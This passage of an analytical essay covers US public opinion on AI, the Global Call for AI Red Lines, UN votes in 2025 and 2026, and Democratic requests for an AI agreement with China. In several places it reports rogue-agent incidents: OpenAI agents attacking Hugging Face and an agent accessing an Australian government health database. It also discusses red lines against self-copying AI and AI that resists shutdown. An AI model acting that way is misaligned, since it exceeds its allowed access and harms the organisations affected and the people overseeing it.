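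In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026), the economist Max Roser of Our World in Data compared five surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Although each asked a different question, all five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer, that they felt both equally. In March, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or harm in their daily lives, with no middle answer, and 34 percent said more good. The share of positive responses therefore depends heavily on which answers a survey offers.

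Americans have also grown more concerned about AI. When Pew first asked in 2021 whether people were more concerned or more excited, about two were more concerned for every one who was more excited. By 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. The parties are close, with 56 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans more concerned than excited.

Roser left out opt-in polls, which question people who have signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Some of these people click through without reading. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked randomly recruited people the same question, 3 percent agreed. AIPI's surveys use online web panels, which are usually opt-in. Its broad results resemble Pew's, so the public unease they show is probably real, but there is no similar check on its figures for a single bill or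 Senate race.

### A pause, a ban or a slowdown

More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, also found a preference for slowing over stopping.

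The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly everything, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025. Sixty-four percent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. These answers have different implications, since a person who gave the first might welcome superintelligence after a few good tests. Superintelligence also did not exist at the time of the survey, and people may find it easier to forbid than a product they use at work.

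*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Politicians who oppose limits on AI often argue that such limits would benefit China, and this poll suggests the argument is less persuasive to voters than to Congress. However, the poll did not make people choose between the two goals, as a campaign advertisement about losing to China would.

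### What people mean when they say they are worried

Quinnipiac's 73 percent, which made headlines in several countries, is the share of Americans who said they were concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who thinks the chance is one in a hundred could reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", so the figure does not mean that three-quarters of Americans expect AI to kill them.

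Other questions about human extinction produced much lower numbers. The Argument, a political magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, and 27 percent said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In an earlier YouGov survey about technology in general, 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Most of the gap between 27 and 73 percent probably comes from the difference between "likely" and "could potentially", though some may come from the rogue-agent incidents, which became public after The Argument's poll.

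Many people also answer questions about AI without knowing much about it. In March 2026, 34 percent of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they knew "just some" about AI, and 19 percent said they knew hardly anything. Those shares had barely changed in a year. *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys by GovAI, a research group in Britain, found that familiarity with AI was growing but remained uneven.

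People can have a legitimate view on AI without understanding it, just as they are entitled to want safe nuclear reactors without being able to explain how one works. But polls are less informative about their views on specific laws. MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* reported that 82 percent of voters thought AI tools would probably create serious risks without regulation, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. That is good evidence that people want some oversight, but it doesn't show much about whether they would prefer annual audits to public safety frameworks, or whether they would still support a bill after a month of advertisements against it.

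### How 70 percent support can decide few votes

AI also has to compete with everything else voters care about. In March 2026, 66 percent of the 1,001 registered voters in a Fox News (2026) poll were extremely or very concerned about AI. That sounds like a lot, but 86 percent said the same about inflation and 81 percent about healthcare. Gas prices, political divisions, unemployment, terrorism, gun violence and the ability to pay bills also ranked higher. (Beacon Research, the firm that Shelter heads, helped to run this poll.)

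When The Argument's survey made voters choose their two top issues, only 6 percent named AI. A question that lets people say they worry about every issue can't show which ones they would vote on. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to end humanity but did not put it in their top two. This group made up more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely. Perhaps they think no politician can prevent it, or that it is a long way off, or perhaps they did not fully mean it.

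A hypothetical example shows how this affects a politician's incentives. Suppose 70 percent of a state's voters support an AI safety bill and 30 percent oppose it, that 6 percent of each group rank AI among their top two issues, as in Jain's survey, and that a third of those would change their vote over the bill.

| Out of 1,000 voters | Support the bill | Oppose the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Hold this opinion | 700 | 300 |
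| Also rank AI among their top two issues | 42 | 18 |
| Would also change their vote over the bill | 14 | 6 |

Out of every 1,000 votes, a legislator who votes against the bill loses 14 and gains 6, a net loss of 8, or less than one percentage point. That could matter in a very close race, but most legislators do not have close races, and a donor's money might win back more votes than that.

The result can reverse if opponents care more. Suppose 20 percent of the bill's opponents rank AI among their top issues, perhaps because they work for technology companies or hope for jobs at a new data center. That is 60 opponents, 20 of whom would change their vote. The legislator would then gain 6 votes by opposing a bill that 70 percent of the public supports.

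Voters who do care about AI, including those who want stricter rules, also have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted Democrats more to handle AI and 21 percent trusted Republicans more, while 39 percent thought neither party would do a good job. Only 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI. A party that became identified with AI safety might therefore gain some support.

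Salience can rise quickly, so these measurements may already be out of date. Fox News and The Argument polled before the public learned about the rogue agents. November's exit polls can't show how much has changed since, because they combined AI with data centers. Advocates have spent years raising the 70 percent figure in the table, but the 6 percent figure may matter more.

### Do voters care whether a policy breaks international law?

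Foreign support could still help advocates if it made voters more favorable to a safety law, or angrier at a politician who rejected one. Political scientists test this with survey experiments. They describe a policy to all respondents and also tell a randomly chosen group that it would violate international law. Because the group is chosen at random, any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the added information.

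In a small experiment by Simmons, reading about a ratified treaty raised Americans' support for limits on abusing detainees by 11 points. The respondents included many academics.

Michael Tomz (2008) ran some of the earliest experiments on whether international law changes public opinion. He described foreign policy choices to Americans and told only some of them that a policy would break international law. Those who were told this were much more likely to oppose the same policy. This is the most encouraging result for advocates of a red line, because it suggests that illegality itself gives voters some reason to oppose a policy.

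Geoffrey Wallace (2013) studied a harder case, the torture of suspected terrorists, which Americans had been arguing about for most of a decade and on which many had firm opinions. Wallace varied what respondents read about international agreements against torture. The legal information modestly reduced support for torture, and its effect varied with the design of the agreement, such as how precise its rules were. If the same is true of AI, voters may respond more to a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons than to a promise to avoid "unacceptable risks".

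Adam Chilton (2014) studied a domestic issue rather than foreign policy: the solitary confinement of prisoners in the United States. Respondents who read that the practice violated human rights agreements were slightly more likely to support reform. This is arguably the closest parallel to AI safety, since advocates want voters to support a domestic law and a treaty is only one argument for it.

In a 2016 experiment by Chilton and another legal scholar, Mila Versteeg, a bare majority of respondents who read nothing about the law supported torture. Telling others that torture violated international law, or even the Constitution, did not reduce support by a statistically significant amount. This result does not necessarily conflict with Wallace's, because a modest effect is easy to miss in a smaller sample. Together, the two results suggest that legal arguments have little influence once people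 have decided that a policy keeps them safe.

Stephen Chaudoin (2014) asked Americans about a president who was considering trade barriers, and told some of them that the barriers would break an international agreement. This information mainly affected the views of people without strong opinions about trade. Committed protectionists supported the barriers and committed free traders opposed them, with or without an agreement. People with strong opinions about an issue are usually the most likely to base their vote on it, so a treaty may mostly persuade people who will vote on other issues.

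Invoking international law can also reduce public support for a policy. Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree ran an experiment in Turkey, which had taken in more Syrian refugees than any other country. They told some respondents that international law obliged Turkey to accept refugees, and this lowered support for accepting them. In their 2020 article, they call this a "nationalist backlash". People who felt that Turkey had already done more than its share apparently disliked being told that outsiders required it to accept refugees.

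### From torture and trade to AI

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which Americans learn that an AI policy would break an international agreement. The closest is a survey that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. It covered 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose the one they preferred. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology companies, and applied at the national or international level. The researchers combined these features at random to estimate how much each one affected a proposal's appeal.

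Across the seven countries, people preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, and international rules to national ones by only about 3 points. Americans strongly preferred safety but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, while people in the other five countries preferred international ones. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an agreement on AI.

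This is mildly bad news for advocates, because an international label does not seem to win Americans over. But it does not seem to put them off either, although the country's politicians often talk as if it would. People who favored international cooperation in general were more attracted to international AI rules, so the opposing views of American internationalists and nationalists may cancel out in the average. Support for international rules was also stronger for military AI than for AI in the workplace or policing, which would favor a red line on weapons. The study used an online commercial panel with quotas for age, gender and education, so it has some of the weaknesses Roser warns about.

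Lundgren and Tallberg did not say whether China would accept the international rules. An American who is indifferent to "international" regulation in general might still welcome a limit that inspectors enforce in Chinese laboratories, or resent one that binds only the United States.

The older experiments are an imperfect guide to AI because most of them concerned laws that already bound the country, so a violation meant breaking a promise. If other governments agreed on an AI red line and the United States refused to sign, an American politician who ignored it would break no promise. Advocates could say only that ninety countries had agreed to a limit and the United States had not. That message is weaker, and a nationalist might even boast about the refusal.

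Experiments also present the legal claim without rebuttal. In a real campaign, Trump would quickly call a red line a foreign plot against American companies, and voters would hear that as often as they heard about the agreement. This could weaken support for it, just as support for SB 1047 weakened in the poll when respondents learned who opposed the bill.

International law should be more persuasive on AI than on torture, because fewer people have fixed opinions on the details, and Chaudoin's results suggest that people without fixed opinions are the ones who respond. The parties are also closer together on AI than on most subjects. A backlash like the one in Turkey seems less likely, because limiting a few companies' software would not require voters to share their neighborhoods or public services with anyone. But voters with weak opinions are just as open to the industry's arguments, and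 Republicans could turn against AI safety if they came to see it as a United Nations cause.

A red line also can't add many supporters to the general idea of safety standards, because 86 percent of adults already favor independent ones. It could raise support more for a disputed measure, such as stopping the development of powerful systems, which 30 percent supported in Quinnipiac's poll.

Even a generous estimate gives a small political effect. Suppose a red line raised support for the bill in the invented example by 11 points, as in Simmons's experiment, from 70 to 81 percent. If 6 percent of voters still ranked AI among their top issues, a politician who opposed the bill would lose about 12 votes in 1,000 instead of 8. If support stayed at 70 percent but twice as many people ranked AI among their top issues, the loss would be 16. A dramatic international agreement might also make that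 many more people prioritize AI by keeping it in the news for weeks, but these experiments measured what people thought of a policy, not how much they cared about it.

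## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the American refusal

On September 22, 2025, more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures asked the world's governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Many governments have since taken up parts of the demand, as the boomerang pattern requires. But the Trump administration rejected international governance of AI in 2025 and did so again in similar words in 2026.

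### What the Call asks for

Two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They launched it during the UN General Assembly's session in New York, asking for limits that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed the call. They include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former presidents of Ireland and Colombia, and veterans of the fight over California's AI laws such as Senator Scott Wiener and Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur. OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer Jason Clinton, and the Chinese developer Z.ai also signed. The 11 heads of state and ministers whose support the campaign advertises are all former ones, so they cannot offer or withhold anything on a government's behalf.

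Some of the organizers' examples of red lines limit how people use AI, such as by barring governments from letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons and barring anyone from using AI for mass surveillance. Others limit what AI systems can do, by barring developers from building AI that copies itself without human authorization or that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

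The campaign does not endorse any of these examples and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This made the Call easier to sign, because critics of autonomous weapons and critics of chatbots could sign with different red lines in mind, but it also left governments without a specific proposal to accept or refuse.

Red lines are hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on an OECD website, compares two possible limits. A ban on self-replication is fairly easy to test because copying involves identifiable actions. A ban on "power-seeking" is much vaguer, since a system may acquire more computing power only to finish the task its user set. The post also concludes that developers of today's language models probably could not prove that their systems will stay within even a well-defined red line.

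The organizers envision a treaty, an international body to verify compliance, and national governments that write the limits into law, license advanced systems and punish violations. In the United States, most of this would need an act of Congress, so advocates would have to return to domestic politics to get the limits enforced.

The organizers also suggest two more modest steps for the end of 2026. The General Assembly could pass a resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing governments could start negotiating a treaty. Either step would begin a process that might take years.

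### The American votes of 2025

Bengio told the UN Security Council about the Call on September 24, 2025, two days after its launch, according to the UN transcript, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, spoke for the United States that day. The National Interest's *Kratsios On AI* sums up his message as a firm refusal to let the UN dictate American AI policy.

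The United States was open to some kinds of cooperation. A day before the refusal, Trump had offered to lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, using an AI system to verify compliance. That plan would not limit AI itself.

Later that fall, the United States voted against three UN resolutions on the military use of AI. The first two vote counts below are from Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, and the third is from Klare (2025), *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

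| Subject | What the resolution did | Vote | American vote in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Military AI in general** | Arranged informal talks in Geneva | 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions | Yes, on a similar text |
| **Autonomous weapons** | Urged governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement | 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions | Yes, on a similar text |
| **AI in nuclear command systems** | Called on nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control | 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions (in committee) | No such resolution yet |

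The first resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting for governments to exchange views. Only Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia joined the United States in voting against it. Klare reports that the American delegation said the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology.

Most countries opposed the United States in the first two votes, with no visible effect on its position. The United States voted yes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and no in 2025, and the main thing that changed in between was the president. Bruun and colleagues list the new administration and rising geopolitical tensions among the likely reasons for the switch. An American election therefore probably did more to change the country's position than the views of more than 160 governments.

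The Call does not seem to have helped in the states either. California's legislature had passed SB 53 nine days before the launch, so the Call came too late to affect the text. The OECD post listed New York's RAISE Act as an example of an emerging red line, but Governor Hochul still had the bill's ban on dangerous releases removed.

### The Security Council hears from the companies

A year later, far more governments were worried about AI. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

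On September 22, 2026, leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, published a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they want mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to judge the risks. They also want UN members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses agreed thresholds. Those thresholds could become red lines, but the leaders did not propose any. Neither the United States nor China signed.

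In his own speech to the General Assembly that day, Trump flatly refused to accept any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He also compared people who warn that AI could kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026).

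On September 23, France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened the council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers included chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports their requests.

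Altman asked for common standards for measuring AI systems' capabilities and risks, quick and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing newly found vulnerabilities. Amodei wanted governments to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, which would be a red line of the kind the Call asks for. He also proposed global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and systems for verifying that countries keep their commitments. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, suggested making AI companies share full records of what their agents do, but warned against policies based on fear and science fiction.

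Kratsios replied that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He said the United States wanted its allies to share the technology's benefits. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised Britain would seek a single set of global safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

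The meeting was only a briefing. Washington responded to the alarm with a voluntary accord at home, which AI and technology companies signed a week after the briefing. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reports that the companies made a "morally binding" commitment to police themselves after a meeting at the White House.

### The Paris Call and the end-of-year deadline

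France tried again on November 9 with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries signed it that day (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) does not list the United States, Google or Meta as signatories.

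The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the results that are not sensitive. They also promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. Because this promise depends on national authorities, it will mean little for American companies at home until Congress sets binding standards.

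Later that month a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on the governance of civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States and the European Union both objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the draft came from Russia and that its co-sponsors included Belarus and North Korea. European governments that want stricter AI rules evidently did not want these. Nothing reported about the text suggests that it contains red lines.

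By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the Call asked for, and no group of them seems to have opened treaty negotiations. The United States and China have a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, made outside the UN. The phrase "red lines" has spread more widely than actual limits have. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, adopted it in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

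On November 23 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports. His deadline is almost a year later than the one set by the Call.

### What other governments could withhold

The Call's organizers point out that smaller countries have written binding treaties, such as the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines, without the great powers. The United States never joined that treaty. President Barack Obama moved American policy close to it in 2014, which suggests the treaty had some influence, but Trump reversed the change in 2020. A similar treaty on AI would not cover the United States, where many of the leading companies train their models.

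The European Union can at least fine those companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue if they break the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company that has to test its models for Europe may use the same tests everywhere, which would make Americans safer without any change in American law.

Turning this into pressure on Washington is much harder, because Washington can retaliate. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, which fell mainly on American technology companies. Canada dropped the tax two days later. A government that threatened American AI companies to win a safety law might face a tariff instead.

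A few countries could in theory make a stronger threat by withholding chips or the machines that make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the Call for Control and the Paris Call. But ASML depends on American components, and Taiwan, which manufactures most of those chips, depends on American weapons. Neither government is likely to cut off the United States, its most important ally, over AI testing.

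Business is probably the most realistic thing to withhold. Menem pursued European investors in 1998, and the Trump administration now wants other countries to use American AI. The countries behind the Call for Control could threaten that goal by buying AI for their hospitals, armies and tax offices only from companies that pass independent tests. If the companies refused testing, these countries would have to go without some of the best models. They have not announced any such policy so far.

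A foreign government has limited options even when it has been harmed. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can investigate OpenAI or stop buying its products, but it has no comparable way to make Congress regulate the company.

### American companies as a new kind of boomerang

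Altman and Amodei seemed to follow the boomerang pattern in September. Trump had dismissed their warnings as a hoax, so they took the warnings to foreign governments. Anthropic fits the pattern better than OpenAI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Trump had singled out Amodei by name while boasting of his power over AI companies, according to Roytburg. Altman, by contrast, was expected at a White House state dinner that week.

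Still, both companies have domestic political influence, unlike the Chilean families who could not get into court. Anthropic can circulate its own bill in Congress, and OpenAI's president is one of the largest donors to Leading the Future's super PACs. Both companies can also do much of what they asked for without anyone's permission. Altman and Amodei told the council that they would slow down when necessary, but both companies had released new models in the week after first calling for a slower pace, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

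More likely, they wanted to be sure that rivals would be bound too, since a company that delays a dangerous model on its own may lose customers to one that does not. Common standards would also spare large companies from dealing with different rules in every country, and asking for them is good publicity. They may also have been sincerely afraid.

The companies gave foreign governments a warning from the people who make the product, which ordinary activists cannot do. Miliband told the council that "we cannot ignore them because they are right". The companies' testimony had no visible effect in Washington, and the setting may even have helped Trump, who could portray AI safety as a foreign project instead of a worry that most American voters share.

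### When foreign criticism did move Washington

Foreign criticism has influenced American policy on at least one major issue, civil rights. *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), by the legal historian Mary Dudziak, describes how Soviet propaganda publicized lynchings and segregated schools in the United States after the Second World War. Newspapers in India and other countries whose friendship Washington wanted were just as critical. American diplomats reported that segregation was damaging their work.

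In December 1952 the Justice Department filed a brief in *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court case on segregated public schools. The department argued that discrimination "furnishes grist for the Communist propaganda mills" and quoted Secretary of State Dean Acheson on the harm it did to foreign relations. In May 1954 the Court ruled unanimously that segregated public schools were unconstitutional, and the government's radio station, Voice of America, began broadcasting the news abroad within an hour.

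It is uncertain how much the foreign criticism contributed. The Court's opinion does not mention it, and lawyers for the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) had spent two decades working toward the ruling. Dudziak treats the Cold War as one important cause among several. The Cold War gave the federal government its own reason to support Black plaintiffs whose rights it had long neglected.

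Formal appeals to international bodies did much less. In 1947 the NAACP petitioned the UN over the treatment of Black Americans, and the UN took no action. The State Department also punished some Americans who criticized their country abroad, most famously by revoking the singer Paul Robeson's passport.

| What made foreign criticism effective | Segregation in the early 1950s | AI safety in 2026 |
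|---|---|---|
| **A rival for other countries' favor** | The Soviet Union used American racism to win support | Partly present: China competes to supply AI, but it attacks American dominance more than weak safety rules |
| **A conflict with declared ideals** | Segregation contradicted the equality that Washington preached | Mostly absent: the administration openly favors light regulation |
| **Officials who want to satisfy foreign critics** | The State and Justice Departments did | Absent at the top of the administration |
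| **A legal claim at home** | The plaintiffs relied on the Fourteenth Amendment | Absent: the Constitution gives nobody a right to safe AI |

The lack of receptive officials matters most, because foreign governments could not argue the case in an American court or legislature. In 1961, restaurants along a Maryland highway refused to serve African diplomats driving between New York and Washington. The Kennedy administration was embarrassed enough to lobby Maryland for a law against such discrimination, and the state passed one in 1963. The Australian data breach is a similar incident because it directly harmed a friendly government. But the current administration is trying to stop states from regulating AI, so an Australian complaint is unlikely to make it lobby for a stricter state law.

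This condition could change quickly. A president who wanted allies' help with China, or who had promised AI regulation during the campaign, might find the allies' complaints useful. Foreign pressure would then strengthen officials who already wanted to act, much as it did in 1952.

### States that make their own agreements abroad

A foreign government that fails to persuade the federal government can also talk to a state. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Governor Newsom was in New York during the September meetings, but had come for climate discussions. California has signed climate partnerships with China, Canada, New Zealand and other countries. Its carbon permit market has also been linked with Québec's since 2014, so companies in either place can use permits issued by the other.

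The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power, which could cover almost anything a governor signs. But in *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a dispute over a state border, the Supreme Court interpreted the rule as requiring consent mainly for agreements that would increase states' power at the federal government's expense. Most of California's climate partnerships are also nonbinding, so they create few legal obligations to challenge.

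The first Trump administration tested these limits in 2019 by suing California over the link with Québec. A federal judge ruled in 2020 that the agreement was not a treaty and did not need Congress's consent, and later that it did not unlawfully interfere with foreign policy. The federal government appealed, then dropped the case after Joe Biden became president.

States have lost when they worked against a specific federal policy. A Massachusetts law penalized companies that did business with Burma's military government. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) because Congress had passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. An AI agreement would be more likely to be struck down if Congress had legislated on the same subject, or if the president had made a conflicting deal with another country.

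As of early December 2026, no state seems to have signed a similar agreement on the safety of frontier AI. Wiener signed the Global Call, but he did so as an individual and could not commit California to anything.

A modest agreement should be legally safe. For example, California could compare testing methods with Britain's AI Security Institute, or arrange with Australia to exchange warnings about rogue agents. SB 53 does not clearly allow officials to give companies' confidential incident reports to a foreign government, so legislators might have to amend it first.

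A joint ban on self-copying AI would be much more vulnerable in court. Trump has told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects global control of AI, and his lawyers would argue that California was conducting a rival foreign policy. California and a foreign government could reduce that risk by each making a nonbinding promise to pass its own ban. The California legislature would then have to pass the state's ban, and the governor could veto it.

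## Members of Congress who ask for a red line or a deal with China

Opponents of AI regulation in Washington argue that China will pull ahead if the United States restrains its companies, an argument that appeals to both parties. An agreement that verifiably bound both countries would answer it. In September 2026, several groups of Democrats in Congress asked President Trump to seek an international agreement on AI, most of them naming China. Trump met President Xi Jinping of China that month and again in November. The two governments agreed to discuss AI and set up a channel for handling incidents, but they did not agree to limit what their companies may build.

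### The argument from competition with China

Trump has said that beating China is what matters most in the AI race, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Many Democrats also worry about competition from China. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Pete Ricketts led 16 senators in a resolution on the threat from China. Coons's office warned that Beijing wanted looser American controls on chip exports so that it could "surpass us in the artificial intelligence race" (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026). The cryptocurrency news site BeInCrypto, in *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*, reports that Democrats cited competition with China when they rejected an earlier proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to pause AI development.

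The argument is strongest against a cap on training or a pause. A simple game with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each government can restrain its AI companies or let them race. Officials on both sides think AI is dangerous but fear the other side's dominance more. In each cell, the first number is how good the result is for the United States and the second is how good it is for China, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

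| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The AI race can be modeled as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets a payoff of 2 if both race. A law that binds only American companies lowers the United States' payoff to 1, because China keeps racing and wins. A member of Congress who believes these numbers will vote against the law even if she thinks AI is dangerous. She could vote for a limit that binds both countries, because it raises each country's payoff to 3.

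A promise alone doesn't solve the problem. If China keeps its promise, the United States gets a payoff of 3 for keeping its own and 4 for secretly breaking it, and China faces the same temptation. Each government knows the other is tempted to cheat, so neither has much reason to trust the other's promise.

Inspections can make cheating worse than complying. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a secret project early enough for the other country to start racing again, which returns both countries to a payoff of 2. A cheater can then expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2, less than the 3 from complying. The country it cheats can expect 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9, almost as much as if it had never signed. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, the cheater can expect 3.8 and the other country 1.1. With these numbers, cheating is the better choice whenever the chance of detection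 is below one half.

Good inspections of AI would be hard to arrange. Training a frontier model takes a large data center that uses an enormous amount of electricity, so a government would have trouble hiding it. But an inspector inside could not easily tell whether the chips were training a forbidden model or serving customers, and the United States and China would both worry about spies.

The numbers also depend on what officials believe. An official who thinks that even the winner of a race would probably lose control of its AI would rate winning at perhaps 2 instead of 4. That official would gladly restrain American companies if China did the same, and would need inspections mainly for reassurance. An official who thinks the danger is invented would rate mutual restraint below a race, and no inspections could make a deal attractive. Assurance about China can therefore win over only people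 who take the danger seriously but fear China more. Trump calls the danger a hoax, so he does not seem to be one of them.

The table also treats the two countries as equals, although the United States is ahead. A mutual pause would preserve the American lead, so China would probably want something in return. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* notes that Beijing wants to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Looser chip controls would be an obvious request, but NOTUS's *Bipartisan Senators Push Tough China Stance Before Trump-Xi Summit* reports that many senators from both parties oppose concessions to China.

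### The letters of September 2026

House Democrats acted first. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported on September 14 that they were circulating a letter by Yassamin Ansari of Arizona. It urged the administration to "lead a coordinated international effort" to create a global framework for AI. On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected anything of the kind. Another group of House Democrats, including Sara Jacobs and Ami Bera, had asked on September 18 for a sustained dialogue with China on AI safety, which he was more likely to accept.

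The most detailed request came on September 23, the day before Xi's summit with Trump in Washington. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wrote to Trump with 16 other Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, Tammy Duckworth and Maria Cantwell, who had led the fight against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. According to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026), they wanted a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use advanced models. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development to help prevent people from using AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons.

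To guard against cheating, the senators asked for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. They compared the task with nuclear arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on ways to check each other's compliance despite their hostility. The comparison is encouraging about the politics but less so about the technology, because missiles are much easier to count than training runs.

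The senators also questioned the idea that China is racing without rules. China reportedly requires testing and registration for some AI applications, while the American program for testing models before release is voluntary. The senators admitted they did not know how consistently China applied its rules, and they called the safeguards in both countries insufficient.

The letter said that talks with China should not delay stronger American safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, since opponents of regulation could otherwise endorse a treaty and then block everything else until China signed one. It also suggests that these senators would support limits at home without assurance about China.

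Senate Democrats were asking for tougher competition with China at the same time. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced American chips and chipmaking equipment. A photograph in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) shows Warren, who had signed Van Hollen's letter, joining Schumer that day at a news conference about the summit. The two positions are compatible, since a government can slow a rival down while negotiating with it. Chip controls might even give China a reason to bargain. But Chinese officials could suspect that a country that withholds chips and then proposes a pause mainly wants to stay ahead.

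### A ban that does not wait for a treaty

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wanted to put a red line into American law. He announced his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

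The two sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, the same day as the Senate letter and the Security Council's meeting on AI. A summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes its main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence.
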